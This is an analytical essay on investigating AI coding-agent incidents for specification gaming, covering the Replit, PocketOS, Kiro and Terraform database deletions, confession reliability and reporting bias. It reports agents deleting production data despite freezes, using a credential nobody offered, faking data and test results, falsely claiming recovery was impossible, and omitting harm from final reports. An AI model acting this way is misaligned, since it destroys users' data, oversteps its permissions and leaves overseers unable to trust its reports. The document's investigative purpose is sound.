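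The four-question test applies to the action that did the damage, the destruction of the production infrastructure. There was a goal, to remove the duplicates, so the answer to question 1 is yes. Question 2 is whether the action satisfied that goal or appeared to. Deleting production removed no duplicates, and it broke the letter of an instruction to leave the existing infrastructure alone. Grigorev believed for a few minutes that the cleanup had worked because the command had finished, but it would also have finished with the right state file, so deleting production did not make the cleanup look any more successful. The answer to question 2 is therefore no, and the account contradicts gaming even though the answer to question 3 is plainly yes.

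The best explanation is a wrong-target error, since the same command with the intended state file would have served the task. The incident isn't specification gaming even on the broad reading, which counts the removal of an obstacle. The agent did meet an obstacle when it could not delete some resources individually, but the production database wasn't that obstacle. If a log showed that the agent had seen production resources on the list and gone ahead anyway, this would be a much worse case of disregarding an instruction, but still not gaming.

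Google's disk erasure was similar. In both incidents, a cleanup began after an operation had stopped halfway, and the next step used a list as if its meaning hadn't changed. No language model took part in Google's outage, so no one is tempted to attribute a motive to the automation. Claude Code may still have had a bad habit, but Google's outage shows that this kind of loss can happen without one.

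### How hindsight and search habits affect the grade

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). His participants read about an event with several possible outcomes, and he told some of them that a particular outcome had occurred. Those he told judged that outcome more likely than the others did, even when what he told them was false. They were largely unaware of the effect and overestimated how much they would have known without being told. Cook considers this bias the main obstacle to investigating accidents, because it makes the warning signs look more obvious than they did to the people involved.

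With coding agents, hindsight bias mostly pushes readers towards a finding of gaming. Once they know that the state file listed the production database, they struggle to imagine that the agent didn't know, and an honest mistake starts to look like indifference. Hindsight can also lead readers to blame the user, who "should have" stopped the command, and they then favour the explanation that somebody gave the agent too much access. For human witnesses, Allspaw advises rebuilding what they saw and expected at each juncture. With a session log, an investigator can do this directly by reading up to the line before the damaging command and asking what was likely to happen next.

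Outcome bias is a different error, in which people judge a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles together with their results. Although the students had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, they rated the thinking as better and the decision-maker as more competent when things had gone well. The students who were asked whether outcomes should count said they shouldn't.

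None of the four questions concerns the size of the loss. AWS happened to have a hidden copy of Grigorev's database. Without it, the data from older courses would have been lost for good, and the incident would look worse even though the agent had issued the same command. Outcome bias makes people too suspicious of spectacular deletions, most of which are poor candidates for specification gaming. It also makes them too lenient about better candidates, such as the agent that commented out validation code to clear an error, if nothing has gone wrong yet.

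Investigators also have to stop somewhere, and they tend to stop where it is convenient. In a passage that Allspaw quotes, Leveson lists several such places: a familiar kind of event, a departure from a standard, the first thing that somebody could correct, the point where information runs out, and a cause that is politically acceptable. She also cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who thought that operators so often get the blame because it is hard to trace causes back "through" a human. According to *Hindsight Bias*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, human error is typically blamed for over 70% of critical incidents in large complex systems. If Rasmussen is right, some of those incidents were put down to human error because investigators found it hard to trace the causes any further.

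Accounts of the DataTalks.Club deletion stop at different causes. Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Tom's Hardware blames improper supervision. Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he hadn't tested. When a report names several causes, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a study that rebuilds reported incidents, records the one closest to the agent's decision. This rule makes the study's data consistent, but it also stops the explanation at a chosen point.

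When owners write postmortems, ending the analysis early mostly makes them less likely to conclude that the agent was gaming. Grigorev's remedies were deletion protection, backups outside Terraform, a state file in shared storage and a rule that he runs Terraform commands himself. All of them would help whether the agent had blundered or cheated, so he could finish a good postmortem without asking which had happened. A headline saying that an AI deleted a database instead ends the explanation at the agent, where question 4 begins, and so makes the agent look guilty.

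The last bias comes from what the investigator set out to find. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls it the "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find" principle. In a 2009 study of that name, Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight accident investigation manuals, all of which relied on what the researchers called complex linear models of accidents. They argued that the causes an investigation finds reflect the model behind it. Leveson (2004) likewise warns that an accident model can filter the evidence, though a wider model can also lead investigators to consider factors they would otherwise omit.

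This bias can lead people to miss gaming or to see it where there is none. Google's template has headings for the trigger, detection and action items, but none for the check that the agent was trying to pass, so an engineer filling it in could easily leave out evidence of gaming. A safety researcher looking for gaming can find it too readily, because an agent is nearly always working towards something, and a determined researcher can find a check behind almost any command. The four questions carry this second risk too, so it helps to try the rival explanations before settling on a grade.

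### Blameless analysis and the agent's reasons

Writers of blameless postmortems agree not to judge anyone's conduct, but they still look for the reasons behind it. In *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, Allspaw explains that engineers describe what they did, expected and assumed, because investigators want to know why the action made sense at the time. That is close to question 4. If an agent deletes a failing test because the task was to make the suite pass, the deletion "made sense" in this way, and a blameless investigator could say so without calling the agent dishonest.

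In Allspaw's account, an engineer's action made sense because the engineer misjudged the situation or thought the risk worth taking. He assumes that the engineer and the company wanted broadly the same thing. Specification gaming puts that assumption in doubt, since the agent may have read the situation correctly and still tried to pass the check instead of fulfilling its purpose. An investigator who always looks for missing information that would excuse an action may mistake gaming for a misjudgment.

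The practical reason for the assumption is that people who fear punishment hide what happened. This applies much less to agents, because investigators can read an agent's session log without promising it immunity. But a user who expects ridicule may not publish at all, or may leave out the prompt that started the trouble, so it seems sensible to avoid blaming the user while asking harder questions about the agent.

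To answer Question 4, an investigator can also put an agent back in the same situation many times, with and without the check, and see whether its behaviour changes. This wouldn't work with a human engineer, who would remember the first accident. Wang and colleagues use such reruns to test the causes given in reports, though they need many runs because a model's decision varies, and they can't see the original company's logs.

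The vendor may also be unable to read the transcript. Willison quotes a September 2025 postmortem in which Anthropic said some faults were harder to investigate because its privacy controls restricted when engineers could look at users' conversations. In most cases, then, the evidence depends on the user keeping the log and publishing the relevant part. Grigorev's log from that night, if he still has it, would show whether Claude Code called the job boring and what Claude Code had read in the state file before running the command.

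## What agents, users and companies say afterwards

Few readers of an incident report see the session log. They rely on someone else's account, so they have to consider what each source could know and what it had a reason to say.

| Witness | What they are in a position to know | What might colour the account |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The commands and outputs still in its context | The wording of the question it is answering |
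| The user | What they asked for, saw and lost | Wanting sympathy, compensation or an audience, and not wanting to look careless |
| The agent's vendor | How the product works, and sometimes the session itself | It sells the agent |
| The hosting company | The requests that reached its servers and what became of the data | It sells the hosting and may be liable |
| Employees who talk to the press | Internal documents and discussions | Unknown, since readers cannot identify them |
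| Journalists | What the others told them | A dramatic story attracts more readers |

A statement that serves the speaker's interests can still be true, but statements deserve more weight when they harm the speaker's interests, or when two people with opposed interests agree and neither learned the fact from the other.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, an investor who heads SaaStr, a business-software community, spent over 100 hours in July 2025 building an app with a coding agent from Replit, a browser-based programming platform. He was "vibe coding", or describing the software in plain language and letting the agent write the code. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he posted details of the experiment on X every day.

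On 18 July he wrote that the agent had deleted the app's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The database held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. In its own account, published later, SaaStr counted eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. It also reported two facts that help explain the deletion. The development version of the app shared a database with the live one, which SaaStr hadn't realised, and the freeze was only an instruction in the chat because Replit's platform had no way to enforce one.

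The deletion is well established. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it on X and called it unacceptable, although he had a commercial reason to play it down. The cause is much less certain. SaaStr's account says the agent "panicked" when its database queries came back empty and then ran destructive commands, but Fortune attributes the panic and the empty queries to the agent's own answers under questioning. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident, they used a more ordinary mechanism, in which the agent runs the app's tests to check a bug fix and the test setup recreates a table in the shared database.

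Neither version describes a check that the agent would have passed by deleting the records. Emptying a database does not make an empty query return results. Perhaps some failing command would have succeeded once the records were gone, but none of these accounts mentions one. Question 2 therefore stays open, and the deletion is "not shown" to be gaming on the narrow reading. It is also "not shown" on the broad reading, because nobody has explained how the executives' records were in the agent's way. A wrong-target error and a disregarded instruction would together explain everything SaaStr reports.

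After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback would not work. According to Replit's quick-start guide, quoted in The Stack, rolling back to an earlier checkpoint also reverses database changes, and Lemkin did get his data back. He told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known better how often these systems "lie".

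SaaStr lists the agent's false claim about recovery under deception. However, the claim passed no check, removed no obstacle, and made the agent's work look even worse than it was, which contradicts gaming on both readings. Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, which would make the claim a false belief about the system. That explanation is convenient for a vendor, but anyone with the same agent could easily test it by asking about recovery with and without the documentation.

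The invented data and test results are much better candidates for gaming than the deletion, and they came first. On 17 July, the day before he reported the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports". He also said it was lying about a unit test, a small automated test of one part of a program. Headlines collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* give the number of invented users as 4,000.

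Lemkin left the code to the agent, so he judged its progress largely by test results, reports and the data on the screen. The agent's inventions made these checks appear to pass while bugs remained. If Lemkin's description is right, the answers to questions 1 to 3 are yes.

Question 4 is still open. In a video quoted in AI Incident Database, Lemkin says that the agent "finally admitted it lied on purpose", but the evidence for this is again the agent's own statement. More innocent explanations are also possible. Programmers often fill an unfinished page with sample records to have something to display, and an agent might do the same without meaning to pass the records off as real. It might also report that tests passed without having run them. The log could show whether the agent saw the tests fail before it wrote that they had passed, and whether it labelled the people as made up. Until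 those facts are known, the inventions are "consistent" with gaming on both readings.

One false test result may be connected to the deletion after all. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) quotes the thread in which Lemkin announced the loss. He wrote that the agent had lied "again" about the unit tests, and that he found out when a batch-processing job failed. If the agent reported passing tests after wiping the database, the report would have hidden the damage for a while, whether or not the agent knew about the damage. The published quotations don't show whether the report came before or after the deletion.

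Each incident is graded on the action that did the damage, so the Replit incident is graded "not shown". The better evidence of gaming is the agent's earlier conduct, which destroyed nothing and would probably have attracted little attention if the deletion hadn't followed a day later.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, destroyed the company's production database. The founder, Crane, published a long account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

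The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found that its login credentials didn't match what the system expected. It searched for an API token, a string that works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could do anything else. The agent used it to send one request to Railway, the company hosting PocketOS, to delete the volume, or virtual disk, that held the production database and its backups. Crane says this took nine seconds.

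The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to pick up cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane also asked the agent why it had done it. The reply begins by quoting the rule "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" and then admits to violating every principle the agent had been given. Crane presents this as an admission by the agent "on the record, in writing". But the agent also wrote that it had assumed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, which would make this a wrong-target error rather than gaming. It also confessed to breaking a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, but the deletion wasn't a git command, so the agent was stretching the rule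 to cover what it was accused of.

Crane was angry, had lost data that his customers depended on, and had contacted lawyers. He argued that Cursor and Railway had made the disaster "inevitable" and invited reporters to get in touch. A written confession from the product suits that argument. He also disclosed that the token had been left in a file and that he had no recent backup elsewhere. These details are easier to believe because they don't flatter him.

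Railway replied in a blog post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The post confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, sent the deletion request that Crane published, and deleted a production volume. It also confirms that Railway's API carried out the request immediately, although the same deletion made through Railway's web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway could check its own servers and had little reason to help Crane, so these facts are about as well supported as a public account can make them.

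The two sides disagree about what surrounded the deletion:

| Point | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Every token has full powers, with no way to narrow them. | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup process made it easy to create the broadest kind. |
| The backups | They went with the volume. | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate disaster backups offsite. |
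| The data | Railway couldn't say after 30 hours whether recovery was possible. | Railway has since recovered the database. |

The third disagreement is only about timing. On the other two, each side's account favours that side, though Railway concedes that its token setup was confusing. Railway also spends several paragraphs of its post promoting its own agent tools, which it presents as the safer way for agents to access its platform. Tom's Hardware interprets the post as admitting some fault.

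Railway's first reaction was less reliable. Its chief executive told Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". He may well have been sincere, but he was wrong about how his company's product worked. In a support thread called *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told another customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and quoted documentation that said so. That customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did.

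Railway's account adds no evidence about the agent's motives. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated". Railway's servers received only the agent's request, which gave no reason, so this explanation presumably comes from Crane's post. Crane's explanation, in turn, closely follows the wording of the agent's confession. The three accounts may therefore agree on the motive only because they share one source.

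Crane's post, Railway's post and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* include no reply from Cursor about this incident, though the company may have commented elsewhere. Crane quotes a Cursor employee who acknowledged "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement" in December 2025, but that concerned another user, whose agent had kept running commands after he told it not to run anything.

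Neither Crane nor Railway reports whether deleting the volume made the credential mismatch go away. If it did, and if the error served as the agent's check, the answer to question 2 would be yes. Question 3 is also uncertain, because wiping a disposable staging disk to reset its login details might have been a crude but legitimate repair. The deletion is therefore "not shown" to be gaming on the narrow reading.

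PocketOS comes closer on the broad reading, which counts removing an obstacle. The agent was blocked and could have stopped to ask, but it searched for a credential that nobody had offered it. The answer to question 2 still depends on whether the deletion cleared the obstacle, so the grade remains "not shown". A line from the session showing the result of the next login attempt might raise it to "consistent", but Crane had no reason to include one, since it made no difference to his complaint against either company.

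### Why a confession is weak evidence of motive

When a user asks an agent to explain itself, the model answers from the conversation so far, including the commands and their outputs. It has no separate memory of why it chose a command, unless it wrote its reasons down at the time and the program kept them. It writes the explanation afterwards, to fit a transcript that now includes the damage and the user's angry messages.

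The wording of a question can also affect the agent's account. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin asked the Replit agent whether it had "deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze". The agent said yes and repeated the accusation as a list of admissions. When asked to score its own bad behaviour, it gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophe. It also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", a phrase people use about themselves that gives very little information about a language model. A neutral question, such as what the agent had expected the command to do, might have produced a different account.

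An agent's confession deserves less trust than a person's, because the agent doesn't risk its job or a lawsuit by confessing. People do, so they seldom volunteer to be blamed when they are innocent. Replit's agent even confessed to more than it had done. It said it had destroyed every version of a database, but Lemkin could still restore it.

In terms of probability, a piece of evidence E multiplies the odds that an agent was gaming rather than making a mistake by

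P(E | gaming) / P(E | mistake).

If an agent confesses about as readily after an honest mistake as after gaming a check, its confession is little evidence that it gamed the check. Nobody has compared the two rates for these incidents. Researchers could estimate how readily an agent accepts blame by giving it a transcript in which it did nothing wrong and accusing it anyway. If it confesses to that too, its other confessions should not convince anyone.

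The details of a confession can still be useful as leads. If the agent writes that it never read Railway's documentation, an investigator can search the log for a command that opened it. If the agent quotes a rule, the investigator can check the system prompt, which shows that the git rule in the PocketOS confession doesn't fit. The investigator can't check what the agent writes about its motives this way, and those motives are the subject of question 4.

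Agents can also fail to disclose harm they have caused. In Wang and colleagues' reruns, a program inspects the files and records afterwards to decide whether harm has occurred, so they could compare what an agent reported with what it had done. The final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%) with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 (37%) with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

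These figures count agents that left the damage out of their reports together with agents that denied it, so they don't show that the agents were hiding anything. An agent that never noticed the damage can't report it, and many of the rebuilt incidents involve a hazard that is easy to miss. Either way, a cheerful final message gives the user only weak evidence that nothing went wrong. If an agent reports success despite the damage, the user may take hours to discover it, and by then it is harder to work out which command was responsible.

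Agents often leave out harm in unprompted messages, but can accept too much blame when they reply to an accusation. The apology letter that Lemkin had the Replit agent write also left things out. He complained that it was full of half-truths and "hid the worst facts". Tom's Hardware places the letter on day 8 of the experiment, before the deletion, so those facts presumably concerned the invented data and the tests. Wang and colleagues set aside the agents' own accounts when they look for causes, and use transcripts only to establish what the agent had seen before it acted.

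### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The third incident has no confession. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption at AWS, the company's cloud business, in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report and prints Amazon's reply.

Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and that the tool decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that is normally required. A senior employee described two outages as "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that in both, engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without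 intervening. The second outage involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer.

Amazon blamed "user error - specifically misconfigured access controls - not AI". It said the interruption affected only one service, a tool customers use to analyse their AWS spending, and only in one of two regions in mainland China. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times story had been at the top of Techmeme, a news aggregator, for seven hours before Amazon published a rebuttal on its own site. In the rebuttal, Amazon added that no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

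Both versions can be true. The permissions explain how a command could reach the live environment, and the employees described what Kiro chose to do there. In its statement to The Decoder, Amazon didn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It called the event "brief" without giving a duration.

Amazon also said that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, since the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. An engineer with the same permissions could indeed have deleted the environment, but Amazon gave no evidence about whether one would have. Although Amazon knows more about this incident than any outsider, it also sells Kiro, so its unsupported assurance that the tool was not at fault shouldn't count for much.

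The Decoder finds it awkward that Amazon introduced mandatory peer review only after the incident if the cause was simply user error, but this isn't a strong objection. A second reviewer might catch a bad command whether a person or an agent proposed it, and a company can improve its approval process without conceding that its AI was at fault.

Amazon's account of the second outage is less clear. According to The Decoder, Amazon said the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and in its full statement the company refers to safeguards introduced after "these events", in the plural. On its own site, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". These statements are compatible if something did happen but didn't affect AWS as Amazon uses the term, though a less careful reader would conclude that nothing happened.

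The four anonymous employees' accounts may not be independent, because all four may have read the internal postmortem Amazon wrote about the outage. If so, the phrase about deleting and recreating the environment may also come from a single source, possibly Kiro's own description of its plan.

Question 1 can't be answered properly from these accounts, because they don't identify the issue Kiro was trying to resolve. Rebuilding a broken environment from scratch could have been a normal repair, if the environment was disposable, or it could have made an error disappear without anybody finding the fault. The incident is "not shown" to be gaming on the narrow reading. It is also "not shown" on the broad reading, because the environment might have been the obstacle, the target of the repair or both. Wang and colleagues couldn't reproduce the cloud version of this incident either, and they attribute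 such failures mostly to reports that describe the harmful command but little of what led up to it.

Amazon's internal postmortem might supply the missing part. The public has an outline of it at second hand.

### How accounts change as they spread

Many readers don't read Crane's post or Amazon's statement, only a headline or an entry in a collection compiled from news stories. Wang and colleagues collected records of 253 agent incidents and compared each with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's postmortem, a vendor's confirmation or the victim's account. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, or 30%. Another 2 conflicted with their sources, and 7 remained unconfirmed.

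The 30% may include mistakes that language models made when compiling the records, as well as errors in the journalism, because models searched for the reports and did most of the checking. The corrections were usually to a number, a date or a model's name. These errors matter for counting losses or comparing products, but most would not change an answer to the four questions.

In one of the two contradicted records, a headline reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster's investigation blamed human error, so there may have been no harmful decision by an agent to grade. Amazon also blamed human error for the Kiro incident, but its statement deserves less trust. Amazon was clearing a product that it sells, whereas a broadcaster gains little by blaming its own people.

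A record can also match its best source and still be wrong, because that source is often a party to the dispute. When Wang and colleagues choose which incidents to rebuild, they rank first-party postmortems highest, then vendor confirmations, with victims' accounts further down and news stories last. This ranking makes sense for finding technical detail, but in the Replit incident the vendor confirmed only the deletion, and almost all the evidence of invented test results comes from the victim.

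Coverage of the PocketOS incident changed the meaning of a figure in Crane's account. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again from the old backup. Computing reported this as a 30-hour outage, and so did *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The summary also describes the agent as "misinterpreting a routine task", but by Crane's account it understood the task well enough and chose an appalling way to deal with an obstacle. Anyone grading the incident from the summary alone would probably blame an ambiguous instruction.

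A few weeks after the dispute over Kiro, Amazon objected to another Financial Times report, this one about outages on its shopping site. It said other outlets kept repeating false claims after the newspaper had corrected some of its initial assertions. Amazon conceded that one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and again attributed it to an error by an engineering team.

Some errors in accounts of the Replit incident directly affect whether it looks like gaming. A Cyber Express headline makes a minor error, saying the agent deleted a "codebase" when it deleted a database. A Cybernews headline is more misleading. It says the agent wiped the database, fabricated 4,000 users and lied "to cover its tracks", suggesting that the invented users were part of a cover-up. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) states outright that the agent "fabricated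 data to cover up the error". Its analysis also refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data.

TechTarget dates Lemkin's complaints about fake data to 17 July, the day before the deletion, and Gizmodo also places the agent's admission of being "lazy and deceptive" before the loss. Data invented on 17 July can't have been meant to conceal the deletion. If Lemkin was right, it concealed bugs. The headline version, in which the agent invented data to hide the deletion, is more sinister, but it omits that the fake data made unfinished work look finished, which is why it resembled specification gaming. The AI Incident Database's description mentions the deletion and the fake data without claiming that one was meant to hide the other. Its automatic classification lists the whole incident as unintentional and files it under a lack of capability or robustness.

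## Which incidents become public

The incidents at Replit, PocketOS and Amazon became public largely through circumstance. Lemkin was already posting about his experiment every day, Crane wanted redress from two companies, and four Amazon employees talked to a newspaper. Most organisations that have trouble with an AI coding tool probably publish nothing. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies, 81% of whom said their organisation had suffered a production incident or outage linked to such tools in the past six months. That is about 243 people, nearly as many as the 253 records of agent incidents that Wang and colleagues collected. The comparison is loose, because the survey covered all AI coding tools and came from Undo, which sells debugging software. Even so, public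 accounts are clearly a small sample of what goes wrong.

Specification gaming is almost certainly less likely than honest mistakes to end up in the sample, because successful gaming tends to leave nothing for anyone to report. Without this bias, a small sample would be good enough.

### From the agent's action to a published report

An agent's action can count as public evidence of gaming only if it does damage, someone notices, someone publishes an account, and a reader recognises the gaming from that account.

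The PocketOS deletion passed the first two filters within a day, when people came to collect their rental cars. By contrast, the agent that Biyani and Dvijotham describe removed a login safeguard while working against a corrupted test. The tests passed and the application kept working. The missing line would do no damage unless an attacker found the gap, perhaps months later. The company would then investigate a hijacked account, and its engineers might never look up which session had produced the code.

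An agent that games a check also disables the warning that the check would have given, so gaming is usually harder to notice than a deletion. There are exceptions. An agent that empties a table to get a migration through causes a loss that somebody will soon notice, and some agents delete the test file in front of the developer. The gaming people hear about is therefore likely to be cruder or more destructive than the rest.

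Publication depends partly on whether anyone noticed the incident. If companies publish mainly to restore confidence, as Adaptive Capacity Labs argues, they have little reason to write about a problem that no customer saw. An engineer who finds a hard-coded test answer during code review will normally just fix it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of public disclosures, notes that controls that work are seldom reported.

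Specification gaming can go unrecognised even in a detailed report. In the Undo survey, more than nine in ten leaders said that serious defects, poorly optimised code or bugs missed by their tests had reached production. Some of those bugs may have got through because an agent gamed the tests, but a postmortem saying "our tests didn't catch this" would fit ordinary poor programming just as well. Engineers may also be wrong about the cause, as 93% of the leaders said that an AI hallucination had led to a misdiagnosis.

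### The selection formula

The effect of these filters is easy to write down. Let G stand for gaming and M for mistakes. For each of them, let *d* be the chance that an episode does visible damage, *p* the chance that someone publishes an account of the damage, and *r* the chance that a reader of the account recognises what happened. Then

reported odds = true odds × d(G)/d(M) × p(G)/p(M) × r(G)/r(M),

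where "odds" means the number of gaming episodes for each mistake. The first ratio combines the first two filters, since damage that nobody notices can't lead to a report. If all three ratios equal 1, the reports show the true odds however few of them there are.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that over some period agents game a check 10,000 times and make 1,000 wrong-target errors.

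| | Gaming | Wrong-target errors |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Visible damage | 0.1%, or 10 | 20%, or 200 |
| Published | 5%, or 0.5 | 5%, or 10 |
| Recognised | all, or 0.5 | all, or 10 |

Gaming is ten times as common as wrong-target errors, but in the reports it is one-twentieth as common. The whole distortion comes from the difference in publication rates, 0.1% for gaming and 20% for wrong-target errors, which shrinks the ratio of gaming to wrong-target errors by a factor of 200. With an expected 0.5 published cases of gaming, there would be none about 61% of the time, and someone who read every report could reasonably conclude that agents don't game specifications.

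Selection can also make gaming look more common than it is, because a cheating or "rogue" agent is a better story than a mistyped path, as the attention paid to Kiro suggests. In another invented case, there are 100 gaming episodes and 1,000 wrong-target errors, and 20% of each do visible damage. That leaves 20 gaming incidents and 200 errors. If half of the gaming incidents but only 5% of the errors become public, there are 10 reports of each, even though the errors were ten times as common.

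Readers can add to this by mistaking an error for gaming. The formula doesn't account for that, because it assumes that a reader either recognises an episode correctly or leaves it out. If readers mistook four of the ten published errors for gaming, the last example would show 14 cases of gaming and 6 errors. This misreading is more likely when agents confess to whatever a user accuses them of.

A good story attracts journalists, but they can't publish incidents that nobody noticed. In the first example, suppose that every gaming episode with visible damage became public, while the share of errors made public stayed at 5%. Reports would then show 10 cases of each, still far from the true odds of 10 to 1.

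Reports alone can't show which distortion is larger. Reported odds of 1 to 20 could come from true odds of 10 to 1 that selection shrank 200-fold, or from true odds of 1 to 200 that selection inflated tenfold. The most plausible guess is that both distortions occur, but in different kinds of incidents. Public reports probably miss most gaming that passes a check without breaking anything, and they probably make gaming look more common among spectacular deletions than it is.

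### What outage reports leave out

People who study failures of online services have dealt with the same problem for years. Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, collected public reports of outages at 32 popular services, including Gmail, Netflix and Amazon's cloud. They searched the web for each service and each month from 2009 to 2015, read the first 30 results of each search, and found 1,247 news stories and postmortems describing 597 unplanned outages.

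Of the 597 outages, 355 (59%) had no known root cause, and only 24% of the descriptions included the engineers' fix. These details were missing even though outages should be nearly ideal for this method. Customers notice them within minutes, time them and complain in public, and Gunawi and colleagues argue that a provider can no longer keep an outage quiet with private apologies and discounts.

The stated causes also need careful interpretation. When a report mentioned "a configuration problem", Gunawi and colleagues recorded it as one without guessing whether a software bug or an operator had caused it. They acknowledge that bugs may therefore account for more than the 15% in their figures. They suggest that automation may partly explain why human error accounts for only 4%, but companies may also be less willing to write that an employee made a mistake. If the outages without a stated cause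 differ from the others, the percentages describe only the outages that companies were willing to explain.

Services that disclose more outages can also look less reliable in the data. Just over half of the services averaged fewer than three outages a year, while one social media service had 23. Most of those came from the company's own press releases, which Gunawi and colleagues take as a sign of high transparency. They warn readers not to use the study to rank services, and they treat their outage counts as minimums. A coding-agent vendor that published every failure would also look worse than a competitor that published none. Uneven sourcing already affects the Agent Incident Registry, whose largest group of records comes from one research site.

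The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) is a broader collection of public reports on software incidents of every kind. Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, counted 1,856 reports from 610 organisations, ranging from social media posts to full postmortems. Nash, who worked on the database, wants engineers to pay more attention to near misses, where something went wrong but no serious harm followed. Organisations rarely publish these, and fewer than 1% of the reports in the 2021 edition covered one, according to ITOps Times.

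One of the exceptions is *The Consul Outage That Never Happened*, from GitLab, which hosts software projects. In 2019 a GitLab engineer noticed that a database server in the test environment could not reconnect to another service after a restart. The team traced this to an expired certificate and found that they had lost the key needed to replace the certificate. The live site was still running only because its existing connections had stayed open, and any interruption would have made servers across the fleet refuse new connections.

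A gamed test that a reviewer catches before release is the same kind of near miss. If companies publish these just as rarely, incident collections will contain very little of the gaming that reviewers catch, even when they catch it every week.

### Aviation, where reporting is easy

One way to make more incidents public is to protect the people who report them. American aviation has done this since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others submit confidential reports of anything they think compromised safety. NASA removes the names, and the FAA offers people who report limited immunity from penalties. By the end of 2023, the system had received more than two million reports, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

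Even with that many reports, the FAA warns that the database should not generally be used "to determine distributions or trends". Some people have never heard of the system, some groups have more reason to file than others, and people file more readily when an incident seems severe. NASA doesn't verify the reports either. But the FAA considers them very effective for finding hazards, which takes far less evidence than measuring trends. In 2023 NASA passed on a warning about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport. Without needing to know how often pilots misread them, the airport replied that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

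Public accounts of coding-agent incidents can show how a system behaves even when we don't know how common the incidents are. The accounts from PocketOS and one other Railway customer were enough to show that a request through the API deleted data immediately. An estimate of how many other customers had avoided this by luck would not have added to that finding.

The immunity rules also matter for gaming because they presumably leave the confidential files with too few reports of deliberate shortcuts, even though the system's designers wanted candour above all. The FAA waives penalties only if the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate". *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, a NASA paper, says that voluntary systems usually have to exclude intentional unsafe acts from protection. A pilot who forgot a checklist therefore has more to gain from filing than one who skipped it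 to leave on time.

The parallel isn't exact, because coding agents don't file their own reports. Users usually file them, and a user may be more embarrassed to describe accepting test results the agent invented than to describe a deletion that took nine seconds.

### Why a rising count does not show a rising rate

Reports of coding-agent incidents could well multiply over the next year, and it would be tempting to read this as agents getting worse. The number of reports depends on three things:

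reports = sessions × incidents per session × share of incidents reported.

Only the number of incidents per session reflects how the agents behave. If people ran ten times as many sessions, agents caused half as many incidents in each, and reporting habits stayed the same, there would be five times as many reports. Calculating the rate requires the number of sessions, which vendors seldom publish alongside a count of failures.

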